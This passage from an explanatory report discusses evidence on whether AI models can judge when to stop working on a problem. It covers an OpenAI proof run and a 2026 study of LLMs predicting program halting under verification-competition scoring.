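OpenAI chose the problems and usually gave the model one prompt for each, so people decided broadly how to divide the effort. The three-hour average is not enough to tell whether the model ended its own attempts or ran into a limit, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The run is therefore better evidence that limited effort works well on problems of unknown difficulty than it is that the model can judge when to stop.

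### Can models predict whether a program will halt?

A model that could recognize endless computations would have a better basis for quitting them. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested whether models could tell if a program would halt on every input, using 2,328 programs from a 2025 software verification competition. About a third of the programs would not. An earlier test in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, used similar programs translated into Python.

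The competition's scoring makes guessing risky:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says the program always halts | 2 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, with a valid proof | 1 |
| Correctly says it can run forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
| Says it doesn't know | 0 |
| Wrongly says it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says it always halts | −32 |

A model should therefore answer "always halts" only if it is more than 94% sure (32/34). To avoid weak guesses, Sultan and colleagues ran each model ten times on every program and recorded "don't know" if its answers disagreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them second and third among the competition's specialized tools, although the models and the tools ran under different computing limits.

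The models were much better at giving the right answer than at proving it. When GPT-5 correctly classified a program as one that could run forever, its proof was valid only 41% of the time. All the models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several processes at once.

An agent doesn't need a proof to decide whether to quit, so well-calibrated predictions of this kind could help it. But the competition can score an answer only if its organizers already know whether the program halts. It therefore leaves out programs like the Goldbach search, where nobody knows the answer and an agent would most need a good estimate.
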